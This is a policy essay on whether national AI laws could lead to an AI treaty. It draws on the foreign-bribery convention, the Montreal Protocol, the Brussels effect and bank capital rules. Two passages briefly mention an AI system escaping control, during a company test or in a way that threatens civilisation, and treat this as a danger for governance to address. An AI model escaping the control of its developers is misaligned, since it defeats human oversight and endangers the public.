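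Brandt (2013) reached the opposite result by assuming instead that other governments are unsure how much damage the pollution does. A costly cut by one country is then evidence that it expects serious harm. Other governments respond by cutting more, and total emissions fall. This works only if the action is credible, and a government may distort its policy before talks to get better terms.

Governments disagree far more about the dangers of advanced AI than about the existence of most pollutants, so information about what another government believes could matter a great deal. If an American law made American companies hold back a profitable model, Beijing would learn something about what Washington believed. It would learn much less from a law that mainly asked them to publish a safety plan, because a government that thought the risk small might pass that too.

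### Foreign bribery from 1977 to 2025

The ban on bribing foreign officials is the best-documented case of a national rule leading to a treaty through complaints about competition. In the mid-1970s, American investigators found that large companies kept secret funds for such bribes. Lockheed, the country's largest defence contractor, had bribed a Japanese prime minister. *Enforcing the FCPA* (Brewster, 2017) finds that Congress was mainly concerned that bribery embarrassed friendly governments during the Cold War and that the secret funds meant companies were giving shareholders false accounts.

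Congress passed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) in 1977. It barred American companies, and foreign companies with securities listed on American exchanges, from bribing foreign officials, and it required listed companies to keep accurate books. Businesses disagreed about the law from the start. According to Sunlight Foundation's *Influence Abroad* (2016), the chairman of Gulf Oil, a company involved in the bribery scandals, endorsed the bill, while the US Chamber of Commerce and the National Association of Manufacturers called it unnecessary and unenforceable.

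No other major exporting country had a law like the American ban on foreign bribery. Germany and Britain let companies deduct foreign bribes from their taxes, and some embassies helped companies work out whom to pay. When the US government's audit office surveyed American firms in 1981, more than 30% of those doing business abroad blamed the anti-bribery rules for lost foreign business. The survey measured what companies believed, and they had an interest in blaming the rules, but politicians took the result seriously.

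Some companies wanted the law repealed. Others, most prominently General Electric, decided that they could do well without paying bribes and wanted their rivals to have to stop paying them too. Successive administrations kept the law but hardly enforced it, which satisfied the companies that wanted repeal. Brewster counts 40 cases between 1977 and 1996, never more than five in a year. General Electric paid the largest penalty of the period, $68.5 million in 1992.

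Besides repealing a law or extending it to other countries, a government can keep it and barely enforce it. Ellen Gutterman, a political scientist whose work Brewster discusses, thinks the US anti-bribery law survived because members of Congress could not easily vote in favour of bribery. Brewster replies that this moral pressure would not have been enough if the law had cost companies much. A state with an AI law could likewise keep a strict-looking statute but give the regulator too little money to enforce it.

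Attempts to extend the ban to other countries failed for two decades, although several senators had expected the law to give American negotiators leverage. At the United Nations, the talks broke down over Cold War politics and whether every payment to South Africa's apartheid government should count as illicit. In the Tokyo round of trade talks, other governments did not accept that bribery was a trade matter. Later, at the World Trade Organization, they wanted better access to the American market in return for anti-bribery rules, and the United States refused. In the terms of the two-country example, the United States offered nothing worth more than 1, threatened no penalty, and could not credibly threaten repeal.

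In 1988 Congress softened parts of the law and told the executive branch to seek an agreement through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that included America's main commercial rivals. Progress was slow even there. OECD members took until 1996 to agree to recommend that governments stop allowing tax deductions for bribes. They concluded a binding convention in 1997, twenty years after the American law and nine after the instruction to negotiate. The convention took effect in 1999 and requires each party to make foreign bribery a crime.

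Brewster thinks the convention would almost certainly not exist without the FCPA, which kept the issue on the agenda and gave American companies a reason to care about it. But other influences did much to change European minds. Economists had gathered evidence that corruption damages development, and in 1996 the World Bank stopped treating corruption as a political matter outside its remit. Bribery scandals at home made it awkward for politicians in Germany, France and Britain to defend bribery abroad. Transparency International, an anti-corruption group, and the International Chamber of Commerce, where General Electric was influential, lobbied for the treaty. In the example's terms, the ban became worth more to European governments, and American pressure made sure that a negotiation was under way when it did.

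The convention then changed how the United States used its own law. Foreign governments had accepted the principle, so they stopped obstructing American cases against their companies and began to help with evidence. American prosecutors could pursue both an American company and its German competitor, which removed much of the objection to enforcement at home. Between 1997 and 2016 they brought 428 cases, more than ten times as many as in the previous twenty years. By 2016 foreign companies had paid seven of the ten largest penalties, the largest of which was Siemens's $800 million. Brewster credits the treaty with making this possible, but also gives weight to an American accounting law of 2002, which brought prosecutors more information and probably explains part of the surge later in the decade.

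Enforcement elsewhere was much weaker. By 2014 well over half the parties had never prosecuted anyone for foreign bribery. *The Long Arm of the Law* (Kaczmarek and Newman, 2011) used data on many countries over time and found that countries were twenty times more likely to enforce their own rules if there had been an American case in their jurisdiction. This may overstate the effect, because American prosecutors did not choose their targets at random, and a scandal big enough to attract them might have prompted a local case anyway. Still, it suggests that many governments did little with the treaty until a powerful state acted against their companies.

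On 10 February 2025 President Trump told prosecutors not to open new cases under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) for 180 days, unless the attorney general made an exception. The White House's *Executive Order 14209* (2025) justified the pause on the grounds that enforcement against Americans for "routine business practices in other nations" harmed the country's competitiveness and therefore its security. Trump also complained of "an uneven playing field", according to ASIS International's *Trump Pauses FCPA Investigations and Enforcement for Review*. American companies had made the same complaint in 1977, when no rival faced a similar law, but by 2025 every OECD member had joined the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention.

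The Justice Department ended the pause early, on 9 June, with new guidelines. Prosecutors were to favour cases involving criminal cartels, threats to national security, clear individual guilt or direct harm to identifiable American companies. By then the department had closed about half of its open foreign bribery investigations through its review, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. The Securities and Exchange Commission brought no civil foreign bribery cases in 2025. Just Security's *A Year Later*, by a former coordinator of American anti-corruption policy, adds that the department cut its number of prosecutors, and that Britain, France and Switzerland set up a joint task force to make up for America's absence.

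Article 5 of the convention says that national economic interest must not influence the investigation or prosecution of foreign bribery. An order that cited competitiveness as its main ground is very hard to reconcile with that. The treaty did not stop the country that had spent twenty years asking for a common rule from relaxing its own enforcement.

The statute did survive the pause. Just Security reports that compliance officers pointed out that prosecutors have five years to bring charges, so a later administration could prosecute bribes paid under this one. In February 2026, prosecutors won a case that the pause had interrupted. An AI law might offer less protection of this kind, because punishing a company later would not undo the release of a dangerous model.

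The bribery case supports the regulate-first argument's claim that a national law can create lasting demand for a treaty, but it gives much less reason to expect a treaty quickly. It also suggests that companies will keep complaining about an uneven playing field as long as enforcement is uneven, even when the laws match.

### What AI companies have asked for

The heads of the leading AI companies have called for common rules more openly than most American companies did on bribery. At a closed lunch with G7 leaders in June 2026, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led coalition to set rules and standards. According to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026), which relies partly on CNBC's unnamed sources, Amodei wanted members to cooperate on access to frontier models and on the chip trade, and wanted China excluded. Sam Altman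 of OpenAI called for an international forum to establish "globally accepted standards for testing".

General Electric had wanted its German and French competitors to be bound by the same law. Amodei's proposal instead calls for a coalition that controls the chip trade and excludes China, which would hold Chinese developers back without asking them to accept any rule. For an American company, that may well be better than having every competitor follow the same rules, at least while the controls work, but it gives China no reason to sign anything. The other members had worries too. Days before the lunch, Washington's export order had led Anthropic to disable its newest models, and European and Canadian officials were already looking for ways to depend less on American technology.

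By September Amodei was asking for more. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, and warned that commercial incentives could drive "a race to the bottom". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* sets out how he would do it:

1. Companies give independent evaluators the same access to their systems as employees have. Anthropic promised to do this on its own.
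2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with governments involved where necessary.
3. Democratic governments seek coordination with authoritarian ones, which Amodei expects to be considerably harder.

Altman promised to match the first step. Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, endorsed the essay but said research was unlikely to slow. He added that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

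Amodei argues that regulation would level the playing field. In a passage that The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes, he says the best method is "regulation that targets all US frontier AI companies", because it also covers those that will not cooperate voluntarily. In November he published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes principles for legislation. Anthropic's closest competitors, OpenAI and Google, are also American, so a federal law would remove most of the disadvantage that Anthropic suffers by being careful, without any foreign government's agreement. Exporters who paid no bribes in the 1980s needed a treaty because their competitors were abroad, but AI companies may find that a national law gives them most of what they want and then lose interest in the harder international step.

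American exporters asked for a treaty after Congress had bound them, whereas the AI companies are asking for rules while the federal government still relies on voluntary promises. A company can drop a promise that it finds too expensive without having to persuade legislators to repeal a law. State laws do bind the companies, but so far they mainly require plans, reports and, in Illinois, audits. Complying costs little for a company with billions in revenue, so it will not put much political effort into having the same requirements imposed on a Chinese competitor.

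Critics doubt the motive. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that unregulated competition is dangerous, but observes that the company asking everyone to slow down is winning and is about to sell shares to the public. The American Conservative calls the plan a cartel, in which established companies would accept burdens that newcomers cannot bear. It reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. A small developer could not comply with rules that required spending on that scale.

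The mechanism relies on self-interest, so self-interest does not by itself count against it. General Electric also stood to gain from the rule it asked for. A rule that burdened the leaders most would be a useful test of a company's support. Such a rule might have thresholds that exempt small developers and limits that apply to the most capable models first. California's thresholds already do this in part. A fixed limit on capability would instead preserve the leaders' position, and the companies behind them would have good reason to object.

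AI companies' views on regulation follow their commercial positions fairly closely. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed. Meta said that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. At the time, Meta was trying to catch up with the leading developers, and much of its reputation rested on models that anyone could download. Such models are hard to fit into rules that assume the developer stays in control of its model.

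Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train advanced AI, sells to nearly all the competing AI developers, so it gains nothing from equalising their costs and loses sales if a rule slows them all down. It publicly attacked the American government's January 2025 plan to limit chip exports to most of the world, and the Trump administration later withdrew the plan. An arrangement like Belfield's chip agreement would restrict Nvidia's sales far more directly than it would restrict any AI developer. Meta and Nvidia both signed the White House Accord, but it imposes no limit on what they build or sell.

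Companies also need a government that will act on their request. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to contain China and shut it out of AI governance. The Chinese accusation has some basis, since the plan includes strict limits on chip exports, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. Trump's answer is a bigger problem for a path to a treaty that starts with national regulation. Brewster records that American businesses fought the bribery law in the 1970s by arguing that it would favour their foreign competitors, and that Congress passed it anyway. With AI, the same complaint is helping to prevent the federal law that was supposed to create demand for a treaty.

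By Kelemen and Vogel's reasoning, the demand should come from the EU instead, since it has the broadest binding rules. But the companies that bear most of the cost of its rules on frontier models are American. They complain to the US government, which has no similar law to extend and would prefer that the EU loosened its law. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American technology companies. He was threatening to use access to the American market to weaken other countries' rules, whereas in DeSombre's cases the United States used it to make them stricter.

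## The ozone treaty: from national bans to a worldwide agreement

The ozone treaty is the most commonly cited precedent for regulating nationally first and agreeing a treaty later. In 1978 several countries banned a common use of the chemicals that destroy ozone. Nine years later 24 countries signed a treaty to cut those chemicals, and nearly every state has since joined. This order of events fits the argument for regulating first, but the science, the chemical market and the largest producer's plans also changed in those nine years, and historians disagree about which change mattered most.

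### The first national bans

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) came into use in the 1930s as coolants, and later as solvents, foaming agents and propellants in spray cans. They were cheap, nonflammable and nontoxic. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, explained why such stable chemicals might be dangerous. CFCs do not break down in the lower atmosphere, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where radiation splits them and frees chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone but is left unchanged by the reaction, so one atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet radiation that causes cancer, so a thinner ozone layer would let more of that radiation reach the ground.

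American companies reacted before the federal government did. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a history of the chemical company DuPont's part in the CFC story, reports that Johnson Wax, a maker of household products, announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays. Other brands followed, which put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Sweden led the national bans in January 1978, and Canada, Norway and Denmark soon acted too, according to Today in Conservation's *Sweden Bans CFCs in Aerosols (1978)* (2018). The United States announced a ban on "non-essential" sprays that March but still allowed CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners. Regulators chose sprays because they seemed frivolous and expendable, according to a 2011 summary of Edward A. Parson's *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (1993).

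The ban gave American producers a grievance much like the one exporters had over bribery. Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that American producers lost 20% of the world market because of the ban, while European producers kept selling CFCs for sprays. American factories had too much capacity, and inflation-adjusted CFC prices did not rise for more than a decade.

### Seven years without agreement

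In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to extend the rules to other uses. DuPont helped to organise producers and users into a lobby, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, but there was little pressure for new rules anyway. The public had lost interest after CFCs were removed from sprays. New reports from the National Academy of Sciences cut the predicted ozone loss from over 10% to between 2% and 4%, and the Reagan administration disliked new regulation. DuPont stopped funding research on substitutes. Its scientists had found several, but they were too toxic or too expensive to compete while CFCs remained legal.

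The United Nations Environment Programme began drafting a convention in 1981. The United States wanted a worldwide ban on CFC sprays, while the European Economic Community (EEC) would accept only a 30% reduction, according to Central College's *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019). Each side was proposing roughly what it already did at home. In 1980 the EEC had told its members to cut CFC use in sprays by 30% and not to add production capacity. The national rules differed, and each government defended the version that would add no costs for its own industry. This runs against the regulate-first argument, which holds that national rules will grow alike and make agreement easier.

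The Vienna Convention of March 1985 was therefore a framework convention with no limits on CFCs. The 43 countries that adopted it agreed to cooperate on research, exchange information and keep discussing controls, as Resources' *Negotiating Agreements on Global Change* describes.

### How the talks restarted

The EPA already had the legal power to go further. Benedick (2005), the former chief American negotiator, points to a 1977 amendment to the Clean Air Act in his Senate testimony, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*. The amendment let the agency regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere and endanger health, so the EPA did not have to prove harm first. In 1984 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the agency for failing to follow up on its 1980 proposal. Under the settlement, the EPA had to propose a decision on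 further rules by May 1987 and make it final by November.

In May 1985, two months after the Vienna conference, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica was about 40% lower than in the 1960s. No model had predicted this "ozone hole". A year later DuPont's own scientists calculated that growing production of CFCs would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario they tried. Joe Steed, one of those scientists, and Kevin Fay, the Alliance's director, also believed that strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted. In September 1986 the Alliance and then DuPont accepted international limits.

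European producers suspected that DuPont had secretly made a breakthrough in substitutes. Their governments listened to them closely, and Benedick recalls finding an official European negotiating instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, a French producer. Some of Reagan's officials tried to reverse the American position. Benedick says they suggested that people could wear hats and sunglasses, but Reagan overruled them.

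Under the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, industrialised parties agreed to freeze their consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut it by 20% from mid-1993 and by 50% from mid-1998. They would also freeze halons, a related group of chemicals in fire extinguishers. Developing countries that used little could wait ten years. The limits applied both to production and to consumption, defined as

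consumption = production + imports − exports

Parties multiply the tonnage of each chemical by its ozone-depleting potential, then add up the results. CFC-11 has a weight of 1 and CFC-113 a weight of 0.8, so a country can increase its tonnage of one chemical if it cuts another by enough.

Stronger evidence came in March 1988, when an international panel reported that ozone had already declined over the northern hemisphere, by up to 6% in winter. Around that time, DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, was still telling the Senate that the science did not justify dramatic cuts, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. Within a week of the panel's report, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

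In London in 1990 the parties agreed to end CFC production by 2000 and created a Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay poorer countries' extra costs of complying. Industrialised countries had consumed more than 80% of CFCs, and early in the talks an Indian diplomat had told Benedick, "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution." China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992.

### How much national law contributed

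The 1978 ban's likely contribution was to make CFCs a poor business in the United States, so that DuPont had less to lose by giving them up. The Rapid Transition Alliance instead credits the ban with spurring innovation that gave DuPont alternatives it could hope to export to Europe. Maxwell and Briscoe, who had help from DuPont officials, give good reasons to doubt this. The ban came too quickly for DuPont to bring a less harmful propellant to market, and the company later abandoned its research.

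The prospect of a second, stricter American rule probably did more to win American companies' support for a treaty. DuPont wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that it preferred a compromise treaty to domestic rules that would have forced a faster phase-out, as long as European producers gained no advantage. This supports the regulate-first argument, because the threat rested on an existing statute and a court deadline, but the claim it supports is narrower than the usual one. American companies supported a treaty when they expected a broad national rule within months, after the ban in place since 1978 had not been enough to persuade them.

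The ozone hole's influence on the treaty is harder to judge. Benedick says that most scientists treated the hole as an anomaly during the negotiations, and he told his delegation never to exaggerate the evidence. Maxwell and Briscoe call it a political trigger, because the image of a hole in the sky alarmed people in a way that gradual ozone loss never had. Both accounts can be true, since diplomats could leave the hole out of their arguments while it changed what Congress and the public would accept.

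*The success and failure of the Montreal Protocol* says that industry changed sides only after it had found substitutes for CFCs, but the profit that attracted DuPont also depended on governments acting first. The company expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of the main CFCs, and few customers would pay that while CFCs remained legal.

In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007) gives most weight to a simpler cause, which is that American officials believed the treaty would bring the United States benefits, mainly fewer skin cancers, far larger than its costs. On their figures, the country would have gained by making the cuts even if nobody else did. If Sunstein is right, national law and the treaty had a common cause, and the law need not have produced the treaty. *Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy* objects that national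 totals of costs and benefits do not always decide policy. DuPont's years of successful resistance support this objection, since ozone loss would have harmed Americans just as much in 1982 as in 1987.

Other historians think the years after 1987 mattered more than the 1987 agreement itself. Falkner (2005) calls that agreement partial and in many ways unsatisfactory, and focuses on the revisions between 1988 and 1995. Parson (1998), in *The Montreal Protocol*, describes a regime that its members designed to adjust as they learned more. Panels of scientists and industry experts told them which uses of CFCs companies could replace, and the members then tightened the limits. By 2005 they controlled more than 90 chemicals, up from 8, and national law had much less to do with this stage.

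Economists also dispute the treaty's depth, meaning how much it changed what states did. Some had concluded that the treaty only recorded cuts that states would have made anyway. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared expected emissions with and without cooperation and reached the opposite conclusion.

### How trade limits changed the choice to join

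A country that stays out of an ozone treaty still benefits from the ozone that others pay to protect. It may also attract the factories that members close, which economists call leakage. Nobody can force a state to join or to stay, so a treaty has to make joining and complying serve each state's own interest, given what the others do. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, the economist Scott Barrett calls such a treaty self-enforcing.

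The Montreal Protocol's main answer was a ban on trade between parties and non-parties in the controlled chemicals and in products that contain them, such as refrigerators. The limit on consumption also helped, because a party that closed its own factories could not simply buy the same chemicals abroad.

A small example shows why this matters. Take eleven countries, with the burden of 4 and the benefit of 3 from the two-country example. Without a trade ban, a country that joins always loses 1, however many others have joined. Now suppose that each country also earns 0.5 from trade in these goods with every partner it is allowed. Under the ban, members trade only with members and outsiders only with outsiders. If *k* of the other ten countries have joined, then

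gain from joining = 3 − 4 + 0.5*k* − 0.5(10 − *k*) = *k* − 6

The next country is better off outside by 1 when there are five members, but better off inside by 1 when there are seven. The stable outcomes are that nobody joins or that everybody does. The prisoner's dilemma has become a coordination problem, and the organisers need to get more than six members. The protocol's drafters dealt with this by having it take effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it.

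The threat to cut off trade also had to be credible. Barrett, in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, thinks it was, because carrying it out would have protected the parties' own industries from leakage. They never had to carry it out, so its effect is difficult to measure, particularly as China and India joined only after rich countries had promised money. *Lessons from Ozone* (2026) argues that the fund mattered most. Barrett thinks the fund and the trade ban depended on each other. With the fund, poor countries that joined were no worse off than if there had been no treaty, and the trade ban made staying out worse than joining. The payments also made the threat look fairer.

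### Ozone and advanced AI compared

DeSombre's research on American environmental rules found a similar use of trade threats. She called the ozone experience "particularly remarkable, and remarkably particular" in the subtitle of *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (2000). Several of the conditions that helped in 1987 are missing for AI.

| Condition | CFCs around 1987 | Advanced AI in 2026 | Holds for AI? |
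|---|---|---|---|
| Few producers | Fewer than six major companies | A few companies, mostly American and Chinese | Yes |
| Substitutes | Known for many uses, at a higher price | Safer versions of some products | Partly |
| A quantity to cut | Tonnes, weighted by harm to ozone | Computing power, with no agreed weight for danger | Partly |
| Agreement on the harm | Incomplete in 1987, strong from 1988 | Governments disagree | No |
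| Low military value | Useful but replaceable | Central to military plans | No |
| Small gain from defecting | Cheaper coolants and solvents | Possibly a decisive lead | Disputed |
| Stricter American rules expected | EPA had the power and a deadline | No equivalent federal power | No |

The match is imperfect even on the number of producers, because DuPont's main competitors were in Western Europe, among America's allies, while the leading AI companies are in two countries that see each other as military rivals. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* notes that many Americans fear regulation would give Chinese firms a "leg up".

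Whether AI has substitutes depends on what a treaty would forbid. If it forbade models that help with cyberattacks, developers could sell versions with stronger safeguards, and those with the best safeguards might profit from the rule much as DuPont hoped to. If it forbade any system above a certain capability level, the closest substitutes would be the kind of narrower tools that Tegmark favours. Customers who want a system that can do any job will not consider a narrower one equivalent, whereas a refrigerator keeps food just as cold with a different coolant.

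Inspectors can count computing power, at least in large data centres, but AI has no equivalent of ozone-depleting potential, a number they could use to compare how much danger a unit of computing adds in different models. Cheating on CFCs is also easier to detect from outside than a secret training run, because the gases escape. In 2018 scientists noticed unexplained emissions of CFC-11, which the parties had by then banned, and other researchers later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell, but even this cheating had gone on for about five years before anyone detected it.

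The biggest difference between CFCs and advanced AI is how much a state could gain by breaking the rules. CFCs had military uses, but Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018) record that military organisations helped to develop and introduce the alternatives. A government that secretly made CFCs gained some cheap chemicals, but one that secretly built far more capable AI might gain an advantage its rivals could never reverse, unless Tegmark is right that nobody could control such AI.

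A trade ban modelled on the Montreal Protocol's would most likely cover chips, as in Belfield's proposal. It would work best against a small country that needs access to a large group of members. The United States and China are too large to pressure this way. If either stayed out, the group might never become large enough to make joining attractive.

### Why some still find the case instructive

Barrett points out that protecting the ozone layer looks easy only in hindsight. Benedick says few gamblers would have bet on success when the formal talks opened. The Europeans, Japan and the Soviet Union opposed controls, the models' predictions changed each time scientists refined them, and measurements had not yet shown significant ozone loss outside Antarctica. The treaty then helped improve those conditions. Once companies knew that the CFC market would shrink, they looked harder for substitutes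 and found cheaper ones than they had expected. By this reasoning, governments should not wait until every condition in the table is met.

Josephine Schwab, who leads research on AI governance, draws three practical lessons. She would make specific capability thresholds legally binding before a company may deploy a model, penalize countries for leaving a treaty, for example through loss of market access, and campaign through existing political channels. The exit penalties follow Barrett closely. The thresholds fit the history less well, because the Montreal negotiators limited production and consumption, which they could count, and left scientists to refine the link to actual harm. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a limit on computing power that expert panels regularly revised.

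The political scientists Charles Sabel and David Victor credit the ozone treaty's success to institutions that let industries experiment with replacements and share the results, according to the International Science Council's summary of their argument. Barrett, in Policy Exchange's *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (2009), proposes breaking a large problem into parts and making a separate enforceable agreement for each. An AI treaty that followed this approach might begin with one dangerous capability, such as help with biological weapons, for which safeguards exist and a ban would inconvenience few legitimate customers.

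Barrett also warns that national and international policy have to move together. The Clinton administration negotiated the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases with little support at home, and the United States never ratified it. The Obama administration tried a domestic climate law first, partly because a law needed 60 Senate votes and a treaty needed 67. The bill passed the House in 2009 but never passed the Senate, so regulating first did not overcome the opposition either.

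## How rules spread between countries, and why that may stop short of a treaty

A country's rules can change behaviour abroad without any negotiation. Regulatory diffusion is the spread of one jurisdiction's rules to others through imitation, market pressure or coercion. On the regulate-first path, this is the most obvious way for national rules to become similar. Negotiators would then mainly have to write down what most countries already do. But widely shared rules do not always lead to a treaty. Bank supervisors created a worldwide standard without seeking a treaty, and governments that agreed on banning the cloning of babies tried to write one and failed.

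### Companies that apply one rule everywhere

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way strict EU rules can become worldwide practice. It often starts with companies. A company will follow an EU rule everywhere if the EU market is too valuable to leave and a separate European version would cost more. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, an article on the AI Act, calls these two conditions inelasticity and non-divisibility. The EU's rules must also be stricter than those of other large markets, or companies would have nothing to change.

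*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) applied Bradford's account to the AI Act two years before it became law. Siegmann and Anderljung expected companies to sell some EU-compliant products outside the EU, especially when a rule forced a change early in development and a second version would mean maintaining two sets of technology. They expected this of medical devices and some software for managing workers, but not of credit scoring, because its markets are mostly regional. They thought the effect might also reach general-purpose models, which the draft Act did not yet cover in detail.

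EU rules on advanced AI are more likely to spread abroad when they apply to the model itself than when they apply to the finished service. A developer trains a large model once, at great expense, and a safety test on it gives the same result whoever buys access, so duties to test the model or protect it from theft are hard to confine to Europe. With rules on the finished service, the developer can easily comply only in Europe by adding a label for users there, switching off a feature or releasing the product later. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* reports that some American companies responded to earlier EU digital laws by redesigning only their European services. A developer would have the strongest reason to do this if the EU banned a profitable capability, so the limits that many treaty proposals contain are the least likely to spread this way.

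The best recent figures come from a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of 2,973 companies, which Hajdari (2026), in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, describes. Of the companies that cite the AI Act in their disclosures, 47% have their headquarters outside the EU. That sounds like a large effect, but only 13% of all the companies have a formal framework for governing AI, and 53% of those cite the Act. The number of non-EU companies that cite it is therefore about

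2,973 × 0.13 × 0.53 × 0.47 ≈ 96

or 3% of the sample. Citing a law is also easier than following it. Only 12.4% of companies worldwide have a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions.

Hajdari writes that these foreign companies have no legal obligation to follow the Act, but many of them probably have one, because the Act applies to companies anywhere if people in the EU use their systems. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, treats this direct legal reach as a separate kind of Brussels effect, and the headquarters figures do not separate it from voluntary imitation.

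Even when companies follow EU rules worldwide, they have no duty to keep doing so outside the EU. The practice helps a treaty mainly by making similar laws easier to pass in other countries. A company that already meets the European standard loses little when another government adopts it, and may want its local competitors to meet it too.

### Governments that copy a law

Siegmann and Anderljung give four reasons why a government might copy the EU's rules. The government may think the rules are good and suit its own aims, or its companies may already comply with them. The EU may also promote the rules in international bodies, or offer better trade terms to countries with similar laws.

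Several of these reasons applied to the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. The EU lets personal data flow freely to countries whose protection it considers adequate, so a government that copied the law could secure those data flows for its whole economy. The AI Act offers no comparable reward. A company from a country with an identical law would still have to comply with the EU's version to sell in the EU.

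This may partly explain why few governments have copied the EU's AI Act. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis, names Peru as the main country to have passed laws on the EU model, and doubts that Peru can enforce them. Brazil's Senate approved a similar bill in late 2024 after industry had weakened it. Canada's bill lapsed when its parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Norway is adopting the Act, but it adopts most of the EU's single-market law anyway. Switzerland chose to change its existing laws to fit the Council of Europe's convention, while South Korea borrowed the EU's language about risk but not its demanding pre-sale checks.

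CEPA reports several explanations. Ugo Pagallo, a legal scholar in Turin, finds the Act confusing because it combines product safety, fundamental rights and voluntary codes. Marco Almada and Anca Radu, of the University of Luxembourg, point out that the EU moved before international talks had settled on an approach. Companies must also pay for assessments before they have sold anything. Many governments that worried about privacy see AI more as an opportunity than as a danger.

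The EU has since postponed its own rules on high-risk uses, which gives other governments another reason to wait. But those rules account for much of the complexity that CEPA describes, so their poor reception is weaker evidence of how other countries will view the duties on frontier developers. The clearest copying of those duties has happened inside the United States, where New York followed California. Siegmann and Anderljung also mentioned a possible "California effect" on federal law, and the FRONTIER Act would be an example if Congress passed it. However, the states share a language, a legal tradition and most of the companies concerned, so their experience is a poor guide to whether China would copy California's rules.

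Copying a law can also reproduce its gaps. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that exemptions for defence and national security recur across the countries it covers. Governments often don't publish their military AI rules, so outsiders cannot tell whether a country has secret rules or none. Negotiators would therefore learn almost nothing from national laws about what governments would accept for military systems.

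CEPA does expect that a prominent failure could change this, because politicians would want a law quickly and the EU has one ready. The Act's influence would then depend on whether it covers that kind of failure. It would fit a fatal accident with a regulated product much better than an AI system escaping during a company's internal test.

### Shared technical standards

Companies that sell in many countries would rather pass one audit than several, so they often turn to private standards bodies. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission published a standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023. According to CEPA, the standard requires a company to assign responsibility, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. A second standard, from 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that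 audit and certify companies against the first.

These standards give auditors in different countries a common method, but they regulate only how a company makes decisions. Two developers could both be certified even if one released a model the other would have withheld as too dangerous. A standard also isn't binding until a law or contract refers to it. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules give standards somewhat more force, since members must generally base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist.

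Bayer (2025), in *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance*, thinks standards bodies cooperate well because they avoid arguments about values, and that companies agree on standards more readily than hostile governments do. Bayer would apply this approach to a treaty by leaving out human rights and constitutional principles and starting with the one danger every government should want to avoid, an AI system that escapes control and threatens civilisation. States could add optional protocols on other subjects later.

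The method works better for technical questions than for political ones. Engineers from rival countries could agree on how to measure whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon, and a treaty could then adopt their test. But how much help is too much and who may stop a model's release are political questions. If engineers tried to settle them in a technical committee, governments would probably stop treating the committee as technical.

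### How bank regulators used market access

A government can also spread a rule by making foreign companies meet it before doing business in its market. American and British bank regulators did this in the 1980s with rules on capital, the funding from a bank's owners that absorbs losses before depositors do.

Large American banks had lent heavily to Latin American governments that could not repay. In 1983 Congress passed the International Lending Supervision Act, which required regulators to set minimum capital levels. According to Saylor Academy's *Bank Regulatory Capital Requirements*, Congress feared that higher requirements would put American banks at a disadvantage, so it also wanted regulators to find a way to raise other countries' requirements. Congress gave a similar instruction on bribery only eleven years after passing its law against it.

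The first American rules on bank capital were simple. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the national bank regulators, proposed a minimum ratio of capital to assets in September 1984 and put it into effect the following April, according to the OCC's *Moments in History* (2022). The Basel Committee, a group of central bankers and supervisors from the main financial powers, discussed a common international standard, but the talks moved slowly.

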